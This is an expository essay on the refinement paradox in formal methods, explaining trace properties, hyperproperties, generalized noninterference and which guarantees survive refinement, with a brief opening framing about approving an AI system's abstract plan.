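# The refinement paradox and the approval of abstract plans

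## Specifications, executions and refinement

A person approves an AI system's plan with some details still open, and the system later settles them without asking again. The question is which of the guarantees the person found in the plan still hold when the system acts.

Computer scientists have worked on a closely related question for decades in formal methods, which uses mathematical proof to show that systems meet their requirements. An engineer first writes an abstract specification, which leaves many decisions open, and then replaces it with more and more concrete versions until a computer can run the last one. Each replacement is called a *refinement*. Refinement preserves every guarantee about single runs of a system, but it does not always preserve guarantees about what an outsider can infer from watching the system. A specification that keeps a secret can therefore have a refinement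 that reveals it, which is known as the *refinement paradox*.

### Traces and open choices

A *trace* is the record of one complete execution of a system, written as a sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ …. A state records whatever matters at one moment, such as which keys the user is holding down and what the screen shows. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite. An execution that stops repeats its last state for ever, so finished and unfinished runs can be treated the same way.

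A system is then a set of traces, one for each way it could run, and a specification is the set of traces it allows. Abadi and Lamport (1988) explain in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* that a table of inputs and outputs may be enough to specify a simple program, but a complex system receives inputs and produces outputs the whole time it is running, so only the possible sequences of those events describe it adequately. Because systems and specifications are both sets of traces, comparing them means comparing sets.

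An *open choice* (technically, nondeterminism) is a point at which a specification allows more than one continuation, so that two allowed traces agree up to that point and then differ. The specification "output a whole number from 1 to 3" has one open choice with three continuations. It assigns no probabilities to them, so a program that always outputs 2 meets it just as well as one that rolls a die.

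A serious example is the operating-system kernel that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues verified by machine-checked proof in *seL4* (2009). A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, and one of its jobs is to decide which thread, or running strand of a program, gets the processor next. The abstract specification of seL4 lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread, which does nothing. Read literally, that would allow a scheduler that always idles. In the next specification down, the scheduler chooses by priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. The designers deliberately left the choice open in the abstract specification because nothing they wanted to state there depended on it.

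### Requirements that each trace meets or fails alone

A *trace property* is a requirement that each execution meets or fails on its own. Formally it is the set P of all traces that meet the requirement, and a set of traces T satisfies P when

T ⊆ P,

that is, when every trace in T is also in P. One bad trace is enough for the system to fail, and no number of good ones makes up for it.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. As a set, this policy contains every trace that has no positions i < j with a file read at i and a network write at j. Checked step by step, the trace write, write, read satisfies the policy, while write, read, write violates it at the third step. Because the policy concerns only the order of events, it forbids any network message after a file read, whether the message is harmless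 or contains the whole file, and allows any message sent before the first read.

The network policy is also a *safety property*, a trace property requiring that some bad event never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, P is a safety property if every trace t outside P has a finite beginning m such that no trace that starts with m is in P. A violation therefore shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In the network example, m is the part of the trace up to and including the forbidden write, so someone watching the run would know at that step that the system had broken the rule. Alpern and Schneider's examples of bad events include two processes simultaneously being in a critical section (a stretch of code meant for one process at a time) and a server handling a later request before an earlier one.

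Many trace properties are not safety properties. The usual example is "every request eventually gets a response". However long a user has waited, the response could still come, so no finite beginning of a trace proves a violation. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called *liveness* properties. Adding a deadline for the response makes this requirement a safety property, because the system has failed once the deadline is missed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on individual executions can be expressed as a combination of the two.

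### Refinement as inclusion

Let A be an abstract specification and C a more concrete one. C *refines* A when

C ⊆ A,

that is, when every trace that C allows is one that A allowed already. Settling an open choice means discarding the continuations not taken, so the set of traces shrinks or stays as it was. It never grows. The program that always outputs 2 refines "output a whole number from 1 to 3", and so does the narrower specification "output 1 or 2".

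Now suppose that A satisfies a trace property P. Any trace of C is a trace of A, because C ⊆ A, and any trace of A is in P, because A ⊆ P. So every trace of C is in P:

C ⊆ A and A ⊆ P imply C ⊆ P.

This completes the proof, which holds for any trace property P, safety or liveness. It makes no assumption about how the implementer settled the open choices, so they may have picked the easiest options, flipped coins or acted with bad intentions. If no trace of A contains a network write after a file read, then an implementer who stays inside A cannot produce such a trace, however hard they try.

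The empty set of traces trivially refines every specification and satisfies every trace property, because it contains no trace that could violate them. Clarkson and Schneider exclude this degenerate case by counting only non-empty sets of traces as systems.

Engineers rely on this result because it lets them prove a property once, for a short abstract description that is manageable to reason about, and then add detail without proving it again. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, treats it as essential to stepwise development that what developers have investigated in one phase should not need investigating again in the next. Refinement steps also chain, since C₂ ⊆ C₁ and C₁ ⊆ A give C₂ ⊆ A. Klein and colleagues used this to show that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C refine its abstract specification. They proved that a detailed executable specification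 refines the abstract one, and then that the C code refines the executable specification. When they published, they had also proved the security of the kernel's access control at a high level but had not yet connected that result to the refinement proof. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* later made such a connection. It presents a proof of two access-control properties, which limit what a program may write to and how its authority may change, and both hold for the C code by refinement.

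Refinement is also used outside research laboratories. Paris's driverless metro line 14 runs on software developed with the B method, in which the developer proves each refinement step correct. The project contained over 110,000 lines of B models, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), which the maker of the B tools hosts on its website.

All such proofs start from assumptions. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The seL4 project has since extended the proof to the binary, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, but the proof still depends on other assumptions. A refinement proof transfers guarantees from a higher-level description to a lower-level one, and those guarantees apply to the machine only if the lower-level description is true of it.

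### Adding detail

Defining refinement as inclusion only makes sense if both sets contain the same kind of trace, but concrete versions usually mention things that the abstract version lacks. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, explains the difficulty with a digital clock that has tape over its minute display. The specification of the taped clock, H, has the hour count from 1 to 12 and start again. Someone then removes the tape, and a new specification, M, describes hours and minutes together. Removing the tape doesn't change what the hour display does, so M ought to refine H.

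M does not implement H if H is written in the obvious way, because H then requires the hour to change at every step, while M has fifty-nine steps in a row that change only the minutes. Lamport fixes this by letting H allow steps that leave the hour unchanged and adding a separate requirement that the clock keep advancing. Every sequence of states that satisfies M then also satisfies H, and Lamport defines "M implements H" as this implication. It is the inclusion C ⊆ A again, expressed in logic.

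On this reading, H allows any sequence of minute values, and M excludes most of them. Adding detail therefore also removes traces, provided one reads an abstract specification as leaving open whatever it does not mention. If the two descriptions use different data, such as a queue in the abstract description and an array in the concrete one, one first translates the concrete traces into abstract ones and then checks inclusion. Clarkson and Schneider call the translation an interpretation function.

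### The observer

Klein and colleagues explain that if someone has proved a security property of the abstract model in Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about what holds before and after each piece of a program, refinement carries the property over to the source code. They note in passing that not all security properties can be proved that way. Those that can't tend to concern what somebody can find out.

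Stating them requires an *observer*, who sees some of the events in an execution and not others. Clarkson and Schneider label each input and output of a system as low or high, and a low user sees only the low ones. Here we call low events *visible* and high events *secret*. For a trace t, vis(t) is the sequence of its visible events. We also assume that the observer knows the specification, and so knows every trace the system could produce. This is cautious, since many real observers know less, but secrecy is weak if it depends on the observer not knowing the specification.

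After seeing the visible sequence o, such an observer knows that the actual trace t is one of those with vis(t) = o. They therefore know any fact about the secret events that holds in all of those traces. Mantel describes a family of security requirements based on this idea, called possibilistic. They require the set of behaviours that fit what the observer has seen to be so large that the observer cannot be certain which of them occurred. Only certainty counts as knowledge, so an observer who can guess the secret correctly 99 times in 100 still counts as ignorant as long as one other possibility remains. This is a real weakness of the approach, though it keeps the mathematics simple.

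Lamport's clock illustrates how much an observer's reasoning depends on the specification. Suppose the tape is back on, so that the hour is visible and the minutes are secret, and the observer knows M but has no other way of telling the time. When the display changes from 7 to 8, the observer knows that the minutes have just gone to 0, because no trace in M changes the hour at any other point. After that, while the display still shows 8, every value from 0 to 59 fits what they have seen. An observer who didn't know M would learn nothing about the minutes from the same change.

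What the observer can infer from one trace thus depends on which other traces look the same, so no trace property can express the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider call the wider notion a *hyperproperty*, a requirement on the whole set of possible executions, which may depend on how they compare with one another. Formally, it is a set H of sets of traces (a new H, unrelated to the clock), and a system T satisfies it when T ∈ H. Their simplest example concerns response times rather than secrecy. The policy is that the mean response time over all executions must be at most one second. Suppose that in one execution the only response takes two seconds. If the system's other executions have one response each, at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, the mean is 0.8 and the system passes. If they take 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 seconds, the mean is 1.1 and it fails. The slow execution is the same in both systems,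 so inspecting it alone cannot settle whether it is acceptable. The proof that refinement preserves trace properties relied on finding each trace of C in P. A requirement like this one has no such P, so the proof does not apply to it.

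## How a secure specification gets an insecure implementation

The smallest system with a secret to keep has one secret bit and one visible bit. The secret bit h comes in from a user, the system puts out the visible bit v, and the execution ends. Each trace can then be written as a pair (h, v). A specification that says only "output a bit" allows all four pairs:

(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1).

An observer who knows this specification and sees v can't work out the secret bit. If v = 0, the remaining possibilities are (0,0) and (1,0), and if v = 1, they are (0,1) and (1,1), so the secret could be either bit in both cases.

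The implementer settles the open choice by fixing one output for each value of h. The user supplies h, so the program has to work for both values. That leaves four possible programs.

| Program | Pairs that remain | What v tells the observer about h |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | Nothing |
| Always output 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | Nothing |
| Output the secret | (0,0), (1,1) | Its value |
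| Output the opposite of the secret | (0,1), (1,0) | Its value |

Each row is a subset of the original four pairs, so all four programs refine the specification and are equally correct by that standard. But the last two reveal the secret. The last row is no safer than the one above it, because an observer who knows the program can flip the bit to recover the secret.

The implementer could also settle only part of the choice. Including those cases, nine refinements allow both values of the secret h, because each value can have the outputs {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. Only three are safe: the two constant programs and the original specification. Removing a single pair from the specification is enough to cause a leak. Without (1,1), for example, an output of 1 proves that the secret is 0, although an output of 0 proves nothing.

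In larger systems, a smaller share of the possible programs is safe. With m secret values and n visible ones, there are nᵐ deterministic programs, and only the n constant ones reveal nothing about the secret. For ten values of each, that is ten programs out of ten billion. Implementers don't pick programs at random, and a program that ignores the secret is often the easiest to write, but a refinement check accepts any of the ten billion.

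### Leaks nobody intended

Clarkson and Schneider's own example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever h is, so as a set of pairs this is the same specification as before. They point out that it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, but that the system that always outputs h refines it and violates the policy. A careful reader might at least foresee this, because the specification explicitly lists h as a possible output.

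Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2006) uses a version without that warning. Its program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, both with values in a set T, and the specification is "choose v from T", which never mentions h. "Set v to h" is still a refinement, because ordinary refinement requires only that the new value of v be in T, and the value of h is. An observer learns nothing new about h from running the specification, but learns its exact value from running this refinement. If T contains 0 and 1, "set v to the remainder of h divided by 2" is also a refinement, and it reveals only whether h is even. Checking a specification for mentions of the secret therefore doesn't protect against such leaks.

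It makes no difference if the visible variable already has a value when the program starts. Naumann and Ngo (2019), in *Whither Specifications as Programs*, list eight transitions between states of two bits, hi and lo, in which hi never changes and lo may end up as 0 or 1. The possible final values of lo don't depend on hi, so the secret is safe. Removing four of the eight transitions can leave a program that copies hi to lo.

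The same kind of leak can happen by accident, even though no competent programmer would write "set v to h" if h was supposed to be secret. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (McLean, 1994) considers a system that takes a set of integers and returns them in some order, with the requirement that secret inputs must not affect the order an ordinary user sees. Suppose the integers are staff numbers and the specification leaves the order open. A programmer who returns them sorted by salary, perhaps because the database already stores them that way, meets the specification but reveals the salary ranking.

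A leak can also arise when no piece of code is faulty. In *A Calculus of Revelations*, Morgan and McIver start from a program that calls a procedure P whose specification leaves something open. Calling P looks equivalent to testing whether h is 0 and then calling P in either case, because both branches do the same thing. Two programmers can then implement the two calls separately, as P₀ and P₁. Both are correct refinements of P, but an observer who can tell them apart learns whether h is 0. Morgan and McIver add that the two procedure bodies could be in another module, hundreds of pages from the test. A reviewer who looked at the test, P₀ and P₁ one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

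### The missing trace

To say precisely what goes wrong, one needs a precise secrecy requirement. Goguen and Meseguer's *noninterference*, the starting point for most of this literature, covers systems without open choices. It requires that removing every command issued by secret users leaves what other users see unchanged. Daryl McCullough extended the idea to systems with open choices, and the result is *generalized noninterference*: every visible behaviour that can occur at all can occur with every possible secret input. Write in(t) for the sequence of secret inputs in a trace t, and vis(t), as before, for its visible events. In McLean's formulation, which Clarkson and Schneider restate as a hyperproperty, a system T satisfies generalized noninterference when

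for all t₁, t₂ ∈ T there is a t₃ ∈ T such that in(t₃) = in(t₁) and vis(t₃) = vis(t₂).

The trace t₃ combines the secret inputs of t₁ with the visible events of t₂. Its secret outputs can be anything. McCullough's own version was stricter, allowing the secret outputs to change only after the secret inputs had changed.

In the one-bit system, let t₁ be (1,1) and t₂ be (0,0). The hybrid t₃ must have the secret 1 and the output 0, so it is (1,0), which the original specification contains. The program that outputs the secret keeps both (1,1) and (0,0), so (1,0) is still required, but the implementer has removed it. The other hybrid, (0,1), is missing too. The program that always outputs 0 has every required hybrid, because its only visible behaviour, an output of 0, occurs with both secrets.

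A trace property only excludes traces, so a system that satisfies it will still satisfy it after some traces are removed. Generalized noninterference requires that if two traces are present, a third is too, and a refinement can delete the third while keeping the first two. Generalized noninterference is therefore not *subset-closed*, meaning that it can stop holding when some allowed executions are removed.

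McLean found the same pattern in a family of secrecy requirements. Each requires that whenever two traces are in the system, some combination of them is too. He used this to explain another known weakness of these requirements, that they can fail when two secure systems are connected so that each takes the other's output as input. The connected system can run only in ways that fit both halves, which may rule out the necessary combination just as an implementer might.

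McLean's example of a failed refinement starts from the system that contains all traces. This system is trivially secure because every visible behaviour can occur with every secret one. One of its refinements contains only the traces in which each secret input reappears as visible output one step later, and that system is insecure. The same example gave McLean a short proof that secrecy is not a trace property. Suppose secrecy were some trace property P. Since the system of all traces is secure, P would have to contain every trace, and every system would then satisfy P, including the insecure one. McLean distinguished this result, which concerns what a certain mathematical framework can express, from the failure of refinement, which concerns which implementations are safe.

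McLean also ruled out added detail as the cause of the leak. Implementations do often leak through details that the specification left out, such as how long a computation takes, but this one only removes some of the outputs that the specification allowed. Removing possible outputs can turn a channel of zero capacity, over which no information can pass, into one with positive capacity.

The one-bit system shows a gap in the formal definition. The set {(0,0), (0,1)} satisfies generalized noninterference because its only secret input is 0, which occurs with both outputs, but anyone who knows the program knows that the secret must be 0. This refinement restricts the inputs instead of fixing an output, and trace inclusion permits that too. Security researchers usually rule it out by assuming that a system must accept every input at any time, which is why the table above includes only programs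 that work for both values of h.

### Who called it a paradox

McLean credits McCullough with noting that ordinary refinement does not preserve many confidentiality requirements. Later authors more often cite Jeremy Jacob, who published on security specifications in 1988 and on the derivation of secure components in 1989. For example, van der Meyden and Zhang cite Jacob's 1988 paper together with McLean's in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers (Part II)* (2013). The problem was common knowledge among specialists early on. In 1991, three years before McLean's paper, Graham-Cumming and Sanders opened *On the refinement of non-interference* by stating it as known, then proposed a remedy. By 2001 Mantel was calling it well known. McLean therefore contributed mainly the explanation of why it happens, and even there he thanks a colleague, Jim Gray, for pointing out to him that these requirements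 are not sets of traces.

Morgan uses the word "paradox" and cites Jacob, but Jacob does not use the term, as Guttman notes in *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*. McLean also describes the failure without it. In *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, McIver and Morgan treat the "so-called" refinement paradox as an established name but object to it in a footnote. They argue that there is no paradox, only a reminder that refinement is relative, since it preserves only what its definition was written to preserve. They point out that ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either, though speed is also desirable.

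They are right that no contradiction is involved, because nobody ever proved that refinement preserves secrecy. But the comparison with speed is less exact. A program can refine a specification and still be slow because ordinary program semantics leaves out time. If each trace included a clock, "every run finishes within a second" would be a trace property, and refinement would preserve it like any other. Adding information to the traces does not help with secrecy in the same way. In the one-bit system, the traces already contain everything relevant, and the leak still appears.

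Banks's thesis *On Confidentiality and Formal Methods* (2012), supervised by Jacob, gives a better reason to expect insecure implementations. Functional requirements set a lower bound on the information a system gives its users, since it has to give them the answers they asked for, while confidentiality sets an upper bound. A development method that checks only functional correctness enforces just the lower bound, so an implementation can pass the checks and still reveal too much.

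### Whether the specification was secure to begin with

A more serious objection to the paradox is that the specification was never secure. If "output a bit" permits a program that outputs the secret, it seems odd to call that specification secure. McIver and Morgan report that Bill Roscoe, a computer scientist who worked on this problem in the 1990s, thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to defend a process that is allowed to behave insecurely. Roscoe's remedy was to accept only systems that look deterministic to the observer, which leaves implementers no open choice to abuse.

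The abstract specification is also as insecure as its worst implementation under McIver and Morgan's own measure of leakage, so refining it loses no security by that measure. They measure an observer's uncertainty about the secret by its entropy, in bits, before and after the program runs. They define the program's capacity as the largest possible drop, over all probability distributions of the secret and all ways of settling the open choices. Copying the secret to the visible variable has a capacity of log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of possible secrets. Shuffling the secret values among themselves, with no effect on the visible variable, has a capacity of 0. For "choose the visible value from L", the capacity is the smaller of log₂|H| and log₂|L|. In the one-bit system that is 1 bit, the same as for the program that outputs the secret. With an eight-bit secret and a one-bit output it is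 also 1 bit, since one output bit cannot carry more.

In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan takes the opposite position on essentially the same program. In his view, "choose v from T" is secure because the observer learns nothing about h from it, and the definition of refinement must change so that it no longer accepts "set v to h".

Both positions are consistent, but they rest on different meanings of "choose". If it means that somebody will settle the matter later, in any way they like and with full knowledge of the secret, then one should assume the worst, and Roscoe's judgement is correct. If it means a choice made when the program runs that cannot depend on the secret, then the specification does protect h, and a program that copies h does not do what the specification describes.

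### Two kinds of open choice

Most specification languages use the same notation for underspecification and run-time unpredictability. McIver and Morgan say that the operator they use can represent either underspecification or the unpredictable scheduling of a distributed system. In underspecification, the specifier has no preference between the alternatives and expects the implementer to pick one. The seL4 kernel's abstract scheduler leaves this kind of freedom, which the next specification down removes. With run-time unpredictability, the alternatives are supposed to remain possible in the finished system, because the observer's uncertainty about which of them occurred hides the secret.

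A specification for a cryptographic program might say "generate any 128-bit key". A program that generates the same key every time refines this specification, because that key is one of those allowed. Whoever wrote the specification surely meant the key to be unpredictable, but a set of allowed traces can't express that requirement. Trace inclusion lets the designer settle every open choice in any allowed way, so a valid refinement can remove the unpredictability.

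A specification's author can record their intention by stating probabilities. McIver and Morgan compare an open choice between setting a variable to 0 and setting it to 1 with the toss of a fair coin between the same two assignments. "Always set it to 1" refines the open choice but not the coin toss, because the toss guarantees a 0 with probability ½ and the fixed program never produces a 0. In their model, the only program that refines a fair coin toss is the toss itself. This approach requires the author to commit to exact probabilities and somebody to build a system that achieves them.

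STAIRS, a method for developing UML interaction diagrams (charts of the messages that parts of a system exchange) step by step, separates the two kinds of choice without using probabilities. One operator marks alternatives the implementer may choose among, and another marks alternatives that must all remain available. A specification is then a set of groups of traces. A refinement may discard traces within a group, but each group must keep a counterpart in the refined version. *Information flow security, abstraction and composition* (Seehusen and Stølen, 2009) presents a framework that covers both information-flow requirements and the refinement of underspecification, so developers can handle both in the same process.

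In the one-bit system, an author who needs unpredictability would put each pair in a group of its own:

{(0,0)}, {(0,1)}, {(1,0)}, {(1,1)}.

All four groups must survive, so the program that outputs the secret is no longer a refinement. An author who only wants to leave the output to the designer would write two groups instead, one for each secret:

{(0,0), (0,1)} and {(1,0), (1,1)}.

The program that outputs the secret does refine this version, by taking (0,0) from one group and (1,1) from the other. But this version should never have passed as secure, because implementers aren't obliged to keep the output 0 possible when the secret is 1. A secrecy check that relies only on what they are obliged to keep would expose the problem in the specification, where its author can deal with it, instead of in the finished program.

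The separation has drawbacks too. The version with four groups also excludes "always output 0" and "always output 1", which are safe. Requiring unpredictability rules out the simplest way to keep the secret, which is to ignore it. The notation also depends on authors knowing which kind of choice they mean each time they leave something open, and it has no way to detect a choice that is marked wrongly.

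### What the choice can depend on

Whether an open choice is dangerous also depends on what information is available to the person or mechanism that settles it. The *choice rule* is how the choice depends on that information. A rule that picks v without access to h can only produce the two constant programs in the table, or switch between them in a way unrelated to h. Both of the leaking programs need to read h. Morgan uses this in an example where the program first sets h to 0 or 1 and then sets v to 0 or 1. He explains that the observer learns nothing about h because even the imagined demon that settles choices at run time cannot see h.

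A designer who writes "output h" doesn't know the value of h, because they write the program before any user supplies a secret. The program can still leak h, since it has access to h when it runs. The danger therefore depends on what information the finished system uses to make the choice, not on whether the designer knew the secret.

A user with access to the secret may want to leak it. McIver and Morgan describe a secret user who acts as a mole, signalling to an accomplice through an agreed code. If the mole, or a malicious program acting for the mole, can influence an open choice, either can deliberately make v equal to h. McIver and Morgan report that Gavin Lowe therefore suggested a model of programs that distinguishes the choices secret users can control from those they cannot. Choices they cannot control may stay open without giving a mole a way to signal.

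Keeping the choice rule away from the secret does not always protect it. Suppose a system uses a hidden bit k, chosen without access to the secret bit h. The system outputs h when k is 0 and the opposite of h when k is 1. As long as k can be either bit and the observer doesn't know which, the output reveals nothing about h. Simple encryption works this way, with k as the key. If a designer then simplifies the system by fixing k at 0, it outputs the secret, even though the designer never consulted h and only settled an open choice in a permitted way. The secret was safe only because the observer didn't know k. Morgan and McIver's rules for secure refinement therefore forbid replacing "choose a hidden bit" with "set the hidden bit to 0", although they allow the same replacement for a visible bit.

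Van der Meyden and Zhang found a similar effect in systems with schedulers, which decide whose turn it is to act. They focused on schedulers whose decisions don't depend on what the secret user does, so that the scheduler would not carry information to the observer. They then let a refinement narrow the scheduler's options and found that several definitions of security no longer held. Of the definitions they examined that concern what an observer can deduce from a run, refinement preserved only those that require the system to stay secure even if the observer learns the schedule. The schedule can have the same role as k. If a secret is safe only because the observer doesn't know whose turn it was, an engineer can expose it by replacing a flexible scheduler with a fixed rota, without touching the secret.

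## Which guarantees survive refinement

Generalized noninterference can fail under refinement because it is not subset-closed. Formally, a hyperproperty H is *subset-closed* when, for all sets of traces T and T′,

T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T imply T′ ∈ H.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. If H is subset-closed, a specification A satisfies H, and C ⊆ A, then C satisfies H by definition. If H is not subset-closed, then some system T satisfies H while a smaller system T′ ⊂ T does not (leaving aside the empty set, which doesn't count as a system). Someone could write T as the specification and deliver T′ as the implementation, and T′ would be a correct refinement that violates H.

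"No others" refers to guarantees that must survive every refinement of every specification. A guarantee outside the boundary can still survive a particular refinement. Generalized noninterference, for example, is outside the boundary, but the program that always outputs 0 satisfies it. The developer has to prove such a guarantee again for the finished program and can't rely on the proof for the specification.

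A requirement that doesn't survive refinement can be weakened so that it also accepts every refinement of any system it accepts. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) does this for a small requirement over three traces. This weakening is useless for generalized noninterference, because McLean's system of all traces satisfies it and the weakened requirement would therefore accept every system. It works better to strengthen the requirement so that every refinement of the system must satisfy the original requirement too. In the one-bit system, nine refinements accept both secrets, and only two of them, the constant programs, pass this test.

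A third option is to have a specification describe a set of acceptable programs instead of a set of acceptable traces, as in Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*. Each refinement step narrows that set, so any requirement that all the acceptable programs meet also holds for the final program, even if that requirement is generalized noninterference. However, the specification's author has to include the secrecy requirement, and the developer has to show that the final program meets it.

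### Runs that are present and runs that are missing

One can tell whether a requirement survives refinement by what evidence refutes it. *Verifying Bounded Subset-Closed Hyperproperties*, by Mastroeni and Pasqua, describes the subset-closed requirements, which do survive, as those that one can refute by showing some of the system's own traces. Once those traces are present, adding others can't repair the violation. One trace is enough to refute a trace property, and two runs with the same visible inputs but different visible results are enough to refute noninterference for deterministic programs. But refuting generalized noninterference requires showing that a run is missing, and refinement can cause that violation by removing runs.

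The same test works on formulas. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, use the Temporal Logic of Actions, in which both systems and requirements are formulas. They consider requirements on a system P of the form

for all b₁, …, bⱼ in P: K(b₁, …, bⱼ) implies that there exist bⱼ₊₁, …, bₖ in P with L(b₁, …, bₖ).

Here each b is an execution, K is a condition on the first j executions, and L relates all k executions. Every published requirement they found that compares a fixed number of executions fits this pattern.

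If k = j, the "there exist" part is empty and refinement preserves the requirement, because whatever holds for all executions of P holds for any selection of them. Ordinary trace properties are the case j = k = 1. Monotonicity, the requirement that a smaller input always leads to a smaller output, is an example with two executions from outside security. If k is greater than j, the requirement depends on certain executions existing, and an implementer may have removed them. Lamport and Schneider can then say in general only that an implementation inherits the requirement if it is equivalent to P, meaning that it has exactly the same executions.

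*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) has a matching theorem for compilers. A compiler preserves all hyperproperties if and only if every compiled program has exactly the same behaviours as its source. The behaviours must be identical because "has exactly these behaviours" is itself a hyperproperty, and a compiler that preserves it cannot add or drop a behaviour.

Refinement can break a guarantee only when "there exists" applies to executions. "For every request there exists a later moment at which the system responds" survives refinement because that moment lies inside the same trace, and an implementer who drops some traces leaves the remaining ones intact.

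Lamport and Schneider also cover refinements that change the vocabulary, as when a screen of characters becomes an array of pixels. If a function g computes the characters from the pixels, g can be used to translate a requirement about characters into one about pixels. The translated requirement survives refinement if it has no "there exist" part. They warn that it may be of little use, because it doesn't constrain pixel details that g ignores. Requirements with a "there exist" part need further conditions, including that every abstract behaviour has a concrete counterpart.

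### Safety hyperproperties

A violation of an ordinary safety property shows in one finite beginning of a trace. Clarkson and Schneider generalize this by allowing several. A tester who can run the system, stop it at any point, reset it and run it again can collect a finite set M of finite traces. M ≤ T means that every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A hyperproperty S is a *safety hyperproperty* if, for every T that violates S, there is such a set M with M ≤ T, and every T′ with M ≤ T′ also violates S. The tester can therefore prove a violation in finite time, and no further runs can overturn the proof.

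Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system's executions, taken together, must never output all k shares. A system that outputs a different share on each run breaks this requirement after k runs, even though no single run would look wrong.

Their Theorem 1 states that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. To see why, suppose that a system T satisfies a safety hyperproperty S but a smaller system T′ ⊆ T violates it. Then some finite set M of finite traces proves the violation, and every trace in M is a prefix of a trace in T′. Since T′ ⊆ T, each is also a prefix of a trace in T. So M proves that T violates S as well, which contradicts the assumption.

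The theorem assumes that any set of traces counts as a system. Clarkson and Schneider warn that refinement can fail if only some sets count. One of their examples is perfect secrecy for encryption, which requires the probability of each ciphertext to be the same for every message. Among encryption schemes with finitely many keys, perfect secrecy is a safety hyperproperty. But if a developer removes some traces, the remaining probabilities may no longer add up to 1, in which case what is left isn't an encryption scheme. Trace inclusion therefore doesn't preserve perfect secrecy.

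The possibilistic secrecy requirements, such as generalized noninterference, are on the other side. One can express each of them as an operation that takes a set of traces and adds the ones that are missing. Whatever finite set of runs a tester has collected, some system contains those runs and satisfies the requirement: complete the runs in any way, then add the missing ones. A tester can therefore never prove a violation. This is Clarkson and Schneider's Theorem 3, and they conclude that possibilistic requirements are never safety hyperproperties. (The trivial requirement that every system meets is an exception.)

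Refinement can break any possibilistic requirement that excludes at least one system. The system of all traces satisfies every possibilistic requirement, and every other system is a subset of it. If such a requirement were subset-closed, meaning that refinement always preserved it, every system would satisfy it. The fact that possibilistic requirements aren't safety hyperproperties doesn't prove this on its own, because some requirements that aren't safety hyperproperties are still subset-closed.

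### Six guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Survives every refinement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No execution spends more than £500 | Yes | An execution that overspends would already have to be in the specification |
| The system eventually sends a report | Yes, if traces are complete executions | An execution that never sends one would already have to be in the specification |
| Observational determinism: executions that start alike for the observer go on looking alike | Yes | Only a pair of differing executions can violate it, and removing executions never creates such a pair |
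| Generalized noninterference: every visible behaviour can occur with every possible secret input | No | It needs certain executions to exist, and the implementer may remove them |
| The mean response time over all executions is at most one second | No | Removing fast executions raises the mean |
| Some execution exists in which the person can cancel | No | The implementer may remove every such execution |

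A small change in wording can determine whether a guarantee survives refinement. A cap of £500 on each execution survives, but a cap of £500 on the average over all executions does not, for the same reason that a limit on mean response time does not.

### How an average goes wrong

The earlier system has responses at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2 seconds, and its mean of 0.8 seconds is within the limit. If the implementer drops the 0.2-second execution, the mean rises to 3 / 3 = 1 second, which is only just acceptable. If they also drop the 0.4-second execution, it rises to 2.6 / 2 = 1.3 seconds and the system fails. Both steps are correct refinements, and the remaining responses are no slower than before. The specification met the bound only because the fast executions offset the slow one.

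Whether a system meets the guarantee also depends on how its response times are averaged. Clarkson and Schneider's formula collects the times in a set, so equal times count only once. If a thousand executions respond in 0.2 seconds and one responds in 2 seconds, the formula gives a mean of 1.1 seconds, and the system fails the guarantee. Naumann and Ngo suggest weighting the executions by how likely the different requests are, which is closer to what a customer would care about. Even with weighting, the guarantee doesn't survive refinement, because an implementer can still replace a choice between a fast and a slow response with the slow one.

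Refinement preserves a limit on the mean response time within each execution, which is a trace property, or on the longest response time in each execution, which is a safety property. If every execution has just one response, the two limits are the same, and they are the weakest requirement that keeps the overall mean within a second under every refinement. The original system would fail this requirement because of its 2-second execution, so the customer would have to reject a specification that met the limit on the overall mean.

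### Liveness survives too

Refinement preserves liveness as well as safety, since the proof for trace properties covers both, so the summary people sometimes give, "only safety survives refinement", is wrong. Clarkson and Schneider use guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually gets a response, as an example of a subset-closed requirement that is not a safety hyperproperty.

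Refinement also preserves some requirements that are neither trace properties nor safety hyperproperties. Mastroeni and Pasqua give an example for systems that handle requests. If two executions receive a request at the same time, there must be some time at which both respond to it. Checking this requires comparing two executions, so it isn't a trace property. It isn't a safety hyperproperty either, because no finite observation can rule out a later shared response time. Refinement still preserves it, because a violation requires a pair of executions that never respond at the same time, and refinement only removes executions, so it can't introduce such a pair.

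The mistaken summary is easier to understand in models where a trace is a finite record of what has happened so far. Lamport points out in his note on *Proving Possibility Properties* that a system that does nothing implements any safety property. If every beginning of a specification's trace also counts as one of its traces, a system that stops immediately is a refinement, even though it never sends a report. This can't happen with complete traces, because a system that does nothing has a trace in which it stays idle for ever, and a specification that guarantees a report has no such trace.

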